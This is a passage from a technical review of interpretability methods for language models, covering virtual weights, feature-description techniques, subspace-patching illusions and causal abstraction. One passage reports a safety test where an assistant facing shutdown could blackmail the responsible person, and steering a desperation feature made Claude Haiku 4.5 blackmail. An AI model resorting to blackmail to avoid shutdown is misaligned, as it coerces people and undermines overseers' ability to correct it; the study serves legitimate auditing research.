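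A different remedy is to use data to select a smaller set of features, while leaving the weights between them unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition prompts, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least 10 of them. For the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, and most of the virtual weights between them made sense. Features for particular numbers in the problem fed "lookup" features, which fed features for the sum. One lookup feature, for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, directly promoted answers ending in 5.

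### Interference in a trained language model

Unrelated-looking connections might still do something useful that researchers have failed to understand. To check, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. They scored these weights in two ways:

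- **Effectiveness** is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It uses the approximation to KL divergence from the previous section, averaged over about 537 million tokens.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the loss rises, on average, when the weight is removed. A negative value means the model does better without it.

The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output promotes the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight worsens every prediction it affects. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times smaller than that of the best weights from "IN", because other parts of the model keep "utions" improbable. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts plausible capitalised endings, such as "T" and "E", at the top.

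Weight size was a good guide for some features. A feature for Chinese text had large, helpful weights to parts of Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of French words had its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script, and those weights were ineffective or harmful. For a feature active on line breaks in code, some of the most important weights were negative. Spaces and line breaks brought in similar amounts of input through attention, and the negative weights from spaces kept the feature mostly inactive on spaces.

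Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. However, the remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, 17 times the model's parameter count. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that filtering out interference won't produce a readable model unless someone also finds better units than these tokens and features.

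The experiment is the best evidence so far that a trained language model contains large weights that only do harm. But the model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of these weights. Effectiveness is also hard to compute for larger models. Turner, Wu and Batson found that it gave results similar to expected attribution, an average that TWERA builds on, and they consider such measures more practical for larger models.

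### Predicting which feature will steer the model

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) tested whether TWERA helps predict what a feature does. They asked a model for the colour of grass in one word and found two middle-layer features that looked almost the same. Both were active on the same token of the prompt, had top output tokens related to green, and activated most strongly on code about the colour green.

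Inhibiting feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Inhibiting feature A changed nothing.

The features that each one feeds, ranked by TWERA, suggest why. Feature A connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as one that predicts the next digits of a code. Feature B connects to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model output "green". If this is right, feature A should matter when the answer is a colour code. When Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting feature A changed its answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. This makes the example much more convincing, because the connections led to a new prediction that could have failed.

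In a second example, the question was what colour a sapphire is, and all three candidate features seemed related to blue. One responded to colours in general. Another had "blue" among its top output tokens, but it fed features for red-green-blue colour values, which suggests that it represented the three colours as a group. The third consistently concerned the word "blue". Inhibiting it changed the answer from "blue" to "red", while inhibiting either of the others left the answer unchanged.

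#### The ranking test

Goel, Kauvar and Turner collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they multiplied its activity by a negative number. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and varied the information it received. They repeated each ranking with the candidates reordered so that the correct feature appeared in every position twice.

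The score is the normalised rank of the correct feature:

(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

It is 0 if the correct feature comes first and 1 if it comes last. Random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and top output tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

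Output tokens improved the average by 0.011 and downstream features by 0.076. Even with all three kinds of information, the ranking was far from reliable, since a score of 0.355 in a group of five corresponds to an average position of about 2.4.

Ten groups is also a very small sample. If each group counts equally, moving the correct feature from last place to first in a single group changes the average by 0.1, which is more than the gain from adding downstream features. Reordering the candidates gives more rankings but no new groups, and Goel and colleagues report no error ranges. They published the result among Anthropic's informal research updates, which are meant to be read like a colleague's account of preliminary experiments at a lab meeting.

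Activating examples scored poorly partly because the features in each group were chosen to look alike by the usual descriptions. The test is useful for comparing kinds of information on hard cases, but it can't show how often the usual descriptions mislead.

The study also does not show how much of the gain comes from the weights. TWERA combines virtual weights with coactivation, and the study does not compare it with a list of later features chosen by coactivation alone. Such a list might also have separated green as a word from green as a colour code, since the two occur in different kinds of text.

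#### Features for desperation

Goel and colleagues also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, so it could resort to blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers had found several features related to desperation and wanted to know whether strengthening any of them would change this behaviour.

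Only one candidate feature had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation. The others connected to features about discussing or describing it. When Goel and colleagues added each candidate to the model's activations, only that one caused the model to blackmail.

An auditor would face this kind of choice, with many plausible features and limited time to test them. But this is only one scenario, and the distinction between describing desperation and acting on it comes from the researchers' own reading of the connected features. Adding a feature also tests only whether the network is sensitive to it, not whether the network normally uses it.

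### Describing features without a dataset

The May 2026 study used weights to supplement activating examples. WeightLens, a method from *Circuit Insights*, tries to do without a dataset of examples altogether. It describes each transcoder feature by a list of tokens, working from the earliest layer to the latest:

1. Multiply the feature's reading direction by every token's input embedding, and keep the tokens with unusually high scores. These are candidates for what activates the feature. Do the same with the writing direction and the unembedding matrix to find tokens that the feature promotes.
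2. Compute the virtual weights from features in earlier layers, keep the unusually strong ones, and add the tokens that describe those earlier features to the candidates.
3. Run each candidate token through the model by itself, and discard it if it doesn't activate the feature.

A final step merges different forms of the same word. The method needs no collection of texts and no language model to write the descriptions, although the third step runs the model being studied.

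The third step is needed because of interference. WeightLens counts an earlier feature as unusually strong if its virtual weight is more than 3 standard deviations above the average. If the weights followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% would pass by chance. For a transcoder with 16,000 features per layer, that would be about 20 accidental connections from every earlier layer.

The weights can be misleading. Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B is active on forms of the word "all", but the input tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. A feature in layer 18 explains it better, because that feature responds directly to "all" and has a very strong virtual weight to the layer 20 feature. On the prompt "The team completed all", the two largest contributors were this layer 18 feature and the token "all" itself.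 WeightLens can discard the three meaningless tokens and use "all" from the layer 18 feature instead.

#### How the descriptions compare

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens with two methods that use activating texts, on about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B. A language model judged four qualities:

- **Clarity:** whether new texts written from the description activate the feature.
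- **Responsiveness:** whether the feature is more active on existing texts that fit the description than on random ones.
- **Purity:** whether the feature is active only on texts that fit.
- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the feature's activity changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output.

WeightLens generally scored higher than the activation-based methods on clarity and responsiveness, but it scored lower on purity. A list of tokens can correctly name some of what activates a feature and still leave out the contexts that matter. For example, one feature in layer 3 is active in Python code that draws plots. WeightLens correctly identified that the token "receptor" also activates it. The tokens "plots" and "plotted" were also candidates because of a strong connection from an earlier feature, but WeightLens filtered them out because neither word activates the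 feature without the surrounding code.

WeightLens therefore works best for features that respond to a word regardless of context. It found validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share fell in the middle layers, where more features depend on context. Descriptions based on activating texts also did poorly on the features that WeightLens couldn't describe, so those features may be harder to put into words.

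The scores are less informative about how features affect the output. WeightLens validates the tokens that activate a feature but cannot check the tokens it promotes, so promoted tokens are an optional part of the description. Faithfulness was low for every method, including those that used activating texts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that changing one transcoder feature rarely has a large effect because the model can produce the same result in other ways.

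### What share of SAE features the weights can describe

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply a similar idea to SAE features in two sizes of Gemma-2 and in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they compute two scores for every token in the vocabulary. They get the input score by multiplying the feature's reading direction by the token's embedding, and the output score by normalising the feature's writing direction and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix.

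They call a feature "semantic" if its top tokens form a coherent group. It has to pass three tests:

- the top 10 tokens have similar spellings, such as "http" and "HTTP";
- the model's own vectors for those tokens are similar;
- a few tokens stand out clearly within the top 100.

An average of 24.0% of features per layer in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B passed by the output score. One feature that passed in Gemma-2-9B had top tokens such as "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest".

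These percentages depend on where Liu and Deng set the cutoffs. They chose a layer two-thirds of the way through each model and set each cutoff at the layer's median, so half of that layer's features always pass each test. The pattern across layers is more informative, because it changed little when they moved the cutoffs. A language model that judged the token lists without seeing the labels mostly agreed with the classification.

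#### Tied and untied embeddings

The pattern across layers differs between the models. Gemma-2 uses tied embeddings, so the same matrix turns tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token scores at the output. Its share of semantic features is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises near the end. The input and output scores give similar curves.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, almost no early features are semantic by the output score, but the share rises to over 50% in the last layer. By the input score, the share starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the network. Features shift from mostly recognising input tokens in early layers to mostly promoting output tokens in late ones.

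Tied embeddings make these roles hard to tell apart. Suppose an early Gemma feature activates on the word "cold" and writes along nearly the same direction as it reads. Projecting its output through the shared matrix then gives "cold" as a top token, even if the feature's role is to pass the word on to later layers. Reading and writing directions are closely aligned in Gemma's SAEs, so a clear list of output tokens from an early-layer feature is weak evidence that its role is to promote those tokens.

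To test the output scores, Liu and Deng removed each of 100 semantic features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the texts that activated it most. As a control for each, they removed a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a writing direction of similar length. Removing the semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by more in 88–100% of pairs. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers for semantic features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for controls.

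Some of this difference is expected, since removing a feature also removes its direct contribution to that token's logit. The test shows that later layers don't usually cancel this direct effect, but it doesn't show that the model's answer changes.

#### Features that direct attention

About three-quarters of Gemma's features fail the token tests, but they may still have a role that the weights can reveal. Liu and Deng looked for one in the next layer's attention heads. Each head computes a query for the current position and a key for every position it can attend to, and it gives more attention to positions whose keys match the query. A feature can change either. To measure this, they multiply its writing direction, again after normalisation, by the head's query matrix to get q and by its key matrix to get k. The score between feature i at the current position and feature j at another is

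q_i · k_j / √(dimension of the head)

A high score means that when feature i is active, the head tends to attend to positions where feature j is active. In all three models, some features at every depth concentrated almost all of this simulated attention on a few others, and some attracted a lot of it from several others. Removing such features on real text changed the predicted attention more than removing comparable features did, by a median factor of at least 43 for features that acted through queries and at least 9 for those that acted through keys.

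In most layers of the Gemma models, features without a coherent list of tokens tended to have stronger attention scores than features with one. The same was true in Llama's later layers, but in its early layers, features that recognised input tokens could have stronger scores. Neither top output tokens nor TWERA would reveal these roles, because both leave out a feature's influence on where the model attends.

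## Whether weight evidence shows a causal mechanism

The methods in the earlier sections produce several kinds of evidence that a direction matters, from singular values to steering results. To conclude that a network uses the direction to represent a concept, a researcher needs four premises:

1. The later weights respond to the direction.
2. Real inputs vary along it.
3. That variation carries the named concept.
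4. The effect on the output runs through the computation that the explanation names.

The coordinate u₁ from the first section violates the first premise, since it accounted for 99% of the variance but had no effect on the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a similar subspace in a trained network, from which a probe could decode a measure of distance. Removing 2, 4 or 8 dimensions of this subspace barely affected accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it substantially. Ablation is the natural test here because a gradient can miss an effect. For example, the unit max(0, x − 1) has a gradient of zero at x = 0 but still responds to x = 3.

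The coordinate u₃ violates the second premise because it had the largest weight but was zero on every real input. Projecting real activations onto the direction and measuring their spread would reveal this.

The third premise can fail even when every intervention works. Suppose a network's output depends on a direction that represents how blue a patch is, and in the dataset every sky is blue and nothing else is. The direction would detect sky perfectly in that dataset, and both adding and removing it would change the output as expected for "sky". Only images outside the dataset, such as grey skies and blue walls, would show that it represents colour rather than sky.

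A counterexample to the fourth premise needs an intermediate step. Suppose we explain a network's output by saying that a concept a activates a later unit m, which then determines the output. In the actual network, m equals a, but the output depends directly on a, not on m. Changing a changes both m and the output, as it would if the explanation were correct. We can detect the error by changing a while holding m at its original value. If the output still changes, the effect bypasses m. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test by holding J-space coordinates fixed.

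Singular values and average Jacobians are evidence only that the later weights respond to a direction. The Local Interaction Basis also uses variance, which is evidence that activations vary along that direction on real inputs. This evidence does not identify which concept the direction represents or the path its effect takes through the network.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching might seem to test most of this at once, because it copies real values from one input to another and measures the effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a single direction can succeed even when the network doesn't use that direction. Such a patch changes the activation x_B to

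x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v

where x_A is the activation on the other input and v is a direction of length 1.

For example, suppose one component of a network has the activation (c, 0), where c is 1 if a concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and the later weights multiply the second coordinate by 2 and ignore the first. The first coordinate is causally disconnected, because it follows the concept but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies. It is always 0, so the component contributes 0 on every real input.

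Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2 from an input with the concept into one without it adds √2·v = (1, 1), because the two projections onto v differ by √2. The table compares this patch with others between the same two inputs.

| Patch into (−1, 0) | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 2 |

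Patching in the opposite direction gives −2, so the output now changes with the concept. The disconnected coordinate differs between the inputs, and patching carries that difference into the dormant coordinate, which affects the output.

#### The experiments

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. In their task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person John gave something to. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about the order of the names into the residual stream, and that "name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use that information to choose a name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these heads but seemed to contribute little.

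The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction in this MLP's activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They trained each direction so that patching along it would make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the other order. The first number in the table is the share of the model's preference for the right name that the patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The second number is how often the patch flipped the prediction.

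| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% / 0.0% | 123.6% / 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% / 4.2% | 140.7% / 74.8% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% / 0.2% | 127.5% / 63.1% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% / 0.0% | 13.9% / 0.4% |

The MLP has 3,072 activations, but its output matrix maps them to only 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. Removing the part of the DAS direction that lay in those dimensions eliminated most of the patch's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect after removal of the part that doesn't affect the queries of three name mover heads. That part can still have a small effect by other routes.

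Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used different names, objects and templates. The effect also appeared in 100-dimensional subspaces, and the researchers found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. They expect similar directions in most MLPs between two communicating components, because the output matrix can write to the direction that the later component reads, and the many MLP dimensions that don't affect the matrix's output usually include some that correlate with the concept.

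They found the same pattern when they changed facts in GPT2-XL, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that patching along one direction is closely related to editing an MLP's output matrix by adding a rank-one matrix abᵀ. For ROME, a widely used editing method, the two were nearly equivalent in layers 20 to 35. Changing a fact by editing a layer's weights is therefore weak evidence that the layer stored the fact.

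### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, dispute the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about distributed representations that an interpretability method should find.

Wu and colleagues' main argument uses a toy network from the original paper. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x, so the third unit carries the signal. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along that unit gives an output of 5, but so does patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected first unit with the dormant second unit. Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part from the third unit's direction, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gave an output of only 1.8, so the test for an illusion would also count the intended direction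 as one.

That result depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace it spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the drop larger, but in this example it removes the drop, so the intended direction passes the test. However, the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the intended one. The test fails here because the output depends on only one direction, so every candidate has the same connected part. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the connected parts can differ more and the test has a better chance of distinguishing directions.

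Wu and colleagues also argue that real activations will usually vary in dimensions that the next weights ignore. In the toy network, activations vary along (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected first unit. An accurate description of how the network writes a concept may therefore include a part that the next weights ignore. This is the same distinction between writing and reading directions as in the first section.

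Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They consider a flip rate of 4.2% a failure to find any structure, since they often see much higher rates and found about 85% in one earlier study. A patch can also remove about half of a very weak preference without changing the answer, as when it lowers the chosen name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in their original paper, where they note that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with this effect could together change the answer. In the factual experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only copy the other input's answer.

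The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues also found flip rates of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups advise against relying on a patch's success alone. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, where no earlier signal at that position can bypass the patch.

### Why optimising for an effect exaggerates it

A patch along a direction both reads the difference between two inputs along that direction and writes it back along the same direction. If Δ is the difference between the activations and w is the direction that the later weights read, copying the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ. Patching along v changes it by

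(w·v)(v·Δ)

The effect is largest when v is halfway between w and Δ. If w and Δ have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, this effect is (1 + cos θ)/2, while copying the whole activation has an effect of cos θ. At 60 degrees, the two effects are 0.75 and 0.5. At 90 degrees, they are 0.5 and 0, as in the illusion. They are equal only when the network writes and reads along the same direction.

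In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) develop this point for general networks, proving that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the two-dimensional example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 2 and patching along (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −2, which add up to 0. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole only when the rest moves the output the other way, so a larger effect needn't mean that the part isolates the concept more cleanly.

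DAS often has a larger effect than copying the whole activation. On the CausalGym benchmark, it typically scores two to three times as high. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested DAS at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction trained with cross-entropy had three times the effect of changing the input. Training with a squared error aimed at the true effect brought the results close to it across fourteen models. At most sites inside the network, directions trained with cross-entropy also had a larger effect than copying the whole state, including at some sites where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

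A direction can be part of the real mechanism and still have an exaggerated effect. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful removed 140.7% of the model's preference, while the whole activation removed 123.6%.

Searches guided by later weights carry a related risk, and its size depends on their objective. A method that ranks directions by sensitivity alone will put u₃ first. Gradient SAEs also favour features with a large estimated effect, but they can select a feature only if it has a positive reading on real text. End-to-end SAEs are trained to match the original output, so exceeding it doesn't improve their score, but they can still match it through a different computation. Uncertainty Region Alignment tests its detectors on shifted activations that no image produced, so it can favour directions because of how the network behaves on those activations.

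*Whose Effect Is It?* tests DAS, not these methods, so it doesn't measure how large their errors are. It does suggest a useful check for any of them, which is whether the chosen direction has a larger effect than copying the whole activation at the same place.

### Controls for interventions

A random direction is the simplest control, but it has to match the learned one in relevant ways, such as the size of the patch. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) fitted subspaces on separate pairs of inputs, chose random subspaces perpendicular to the learned ones, and rescaled each random patch to the size of the learned patch. Without the rescaling, a random patch might have little effect just because activations barely vary within its subspace.

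A random subspace can still be too weak a control. A PCA subspace is stricter because it includes directions along which activations vary a lot. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) used both when copying parts of activations between a language model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. Copying a learned eight-dimensional subspace from the original into the trained version moved the trained version's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, 75% of the way back to the original's. A PCA subspace moved it 22% of the way, and a random one moved it slightly in the wrong direction. In the reverse experiment, the figures were 50% for the learned subspace, 25% for PCA and 10% for random. The researchers fixed the number of dimensions and the layers before they saw any AIME results, so they couldn't choose the settings that gave the largest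 effect.

Step size also matters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. But even a small step can move an activation somewhere no real input reaches. In the two-dimensional illusion, the patch does this by moving the activation only 1.41, less than the distance of 2 between the two real activations.

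Grant and colleagues show that an intervention can produce activations outside the natural distribution even when every copied value is real. If a class's activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They found that mean-difference patching, SAE reconstruction and DAS all produced activations that differed from the natural distribution. This difference doesn't undermine claims about the output if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it can mislead if it activates a normally inactive pathway. Adding a training loss to a version of DAS reduced the difference in a 7-billion-parameter language model without changing behavioural accuracy.

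New inputs test whether a direction carries the named concept only if they break the relevant correlations. Using new names can show that a direction worked only for the old ones, but it can't expose the MLP illusion, which persisted with new names and templates because the disconnected dimensions still correlated with the order of the names.

Removing a direction reveals cases like u₃, where adding the direction changes the output but the original activation has no component along it to remove. It doesn't reveal the two-dimensional illusion. Removing the component along (1, 1)/√2 from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which changes the output from 0 to −1. Replacing the whole activation with its average, (0, 0), leaves the output unchanged, which exposes the problem. A removal with no effect isn't conclusive either, because normally inactive parts of the network can take over when another part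 fails.

Measuring activity in intermediate layers is a more direct check. Makelov and colleagues measured the MLP's output along the direction that the name mover heads read. This output hardly differed between the two name orders in normal runs but differed strongly after the patch, so the intervention had made the MLP send a signal that it doesn't normally send.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to avoid the illusion by dividing activations into subspaces that are as independent as possible, without optimising for a patch's effect. In the two-dimensional example, the readings along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are always equal, so such a method would not separate them. Keeping them together removes one source of impossible combinations, but independent parts of the data needn't be variables the network uses.

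### Several explanations for the same behaviour

The component in the two-dimensional example can also be described as having two active directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, instead of one disconnected and one dormant coordinate. Both directions carry the concept, and their contributions to the output, c and −c, always cancel. The two descriptions fit the same activations and weights and predict the same result for every patch.

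Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer the first description for GPT-2's MLP. They argue that strong signals that almost exactly cancel are unlikely to be common, and that illusory directions exist even when the MLP weights are random. These simplicity arguments are reasonable, but patching can't show which description is right. Their preference also assumes that an MLP is a meaningful unit. If an explanation is allowed to mix coordinates from different components, the illusory direction can be one of its basic variables.

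*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of causal inference. Hypotheses are in the same equivalence class if the available observations and interventions can't distinguish them. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value for every hypothesis in a class and differs between classes. In the red-square example, average Jacobians identify the plane that the later layers read, but not whether its axes are "red" and "square". Uncertainty Region Alignment has a similar ambiguity, because mixtures of its detectors can have the same loss as the detectors themselves.

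Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state which quantity they want to know, which interventions would measure it, and which alternatives their evidence leaves open. They distinguish three kinds of claim, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

- An association claim might be that activations at a layer predict refusal.
- An intervention claim might be that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, under the conditions tested.
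- A counterfactual claim might be that, on one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse.

Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't automatically support the next. Even a successful intervention doesn't show that a direction is the only refusal mechanism, or that it will work on new attacks. To test a counterfactual in a neural network, we can rerun the same prompt with a changed activation, but it's hard to know whether the change altered only the named concept. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, for example, a method can't separate them without an assumption or new data.

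#### When the mapping is too flexible

DAS belongs to causal abstraction, a programme in which researchers test whether a network implements a simpler algorithm. They map parts of the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, change both in matching ways, and check whether the outputs agree. Most studies use a linear map, so each variable corresponds to a subspace.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, almost any algorithm can fit any network that solves the task. Among other things, the proof assumes that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can produce every possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then perform the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network. It identifies the input from an activation, calculates the algorithm's answer, and selects an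 activation that makes the network give that answer.

Unlike the proof, the experiments included networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on the Pythia language models, using a similar task about two names. The maps reached 100% agreement with the algorithm even when the language models had random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect agreement throughout training, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. Agreement under a linear map followed the model's performance much more closely.

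The nonlinear maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names but failed on entirely new names, so testing on new data can expose some overly flexible maps. Linear maps aren't fully reliable either, since their agreement with the algorithm sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but say they can't formally justify that intuition.

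Searching only for directions assumes that networks store concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks can have them. This supports starting with linear methods, but it is weaker evidence that nonlinear variables are rare, because researchers have mostly looked for linear ones.

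### What fixed weights contribute

The weights are still informative despite these problems. Many explanations can fit the same outputs, but an explanation also has to be consistent with the network's single set of weights. A nonlinear map that fits a random network can't change what the next layer computes from the network's activations.

Weight evidence is most conclusive when it rules out an effect. If every effect of an MLP's activations passes through one output matrix, changing the activations within that matrix's null space can't affect the output on any input, including inputs that no dataset contains. A probe or an ablation on a sample of text can't establish that. This argument doesn't apply at most places in a transformer, though. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that all later components are insensitive to.

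Weights can also reveal sensitivities that the test data never trigger. A coordinate like u₃ that is dormant on the test data could become active on an unusual prompt. Sensitivity to a dormant direction gives researchers a reason to look for inputs that would activate it, but it isn't evidence that the network normally uses that direction.

Researchers can also use the weights to make predictions and test them with interventions. In the hexadecimal colour-code example, a feature's connections led researchers to a prompt on which it mattered. In the name-order experiments, Makelov and colleagues ran DAS and also computed the gradient of three name mover heads' attention scores with respect to the residual stream. Those scores depend almost linearly on the residual stream, so the gradient is useful well beyond a single input. It gave them a direction without having to search for one with a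 large effect on the output.

Patching along this direction removed 111.5% of the model's preference for the right name and flipped 45.1% of its answers. Real activations along the direction clearly differed with the order of the names. The direction's cosine similarity to the DAS direction in the residual stream was 0.78, compared with about 0.04 between two random directions. The researchers also confirmed that the earlier attention heads write to the DAS direction, as the proposed mechanism requires.

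These results support all four premises about as well as any experiment described here. But the researchers knew which heads to examine only because others had already worked out much of the circuit for a two-valued concept in a small model. For most directions in larger models, nobody has a comparable account of the computation to test.
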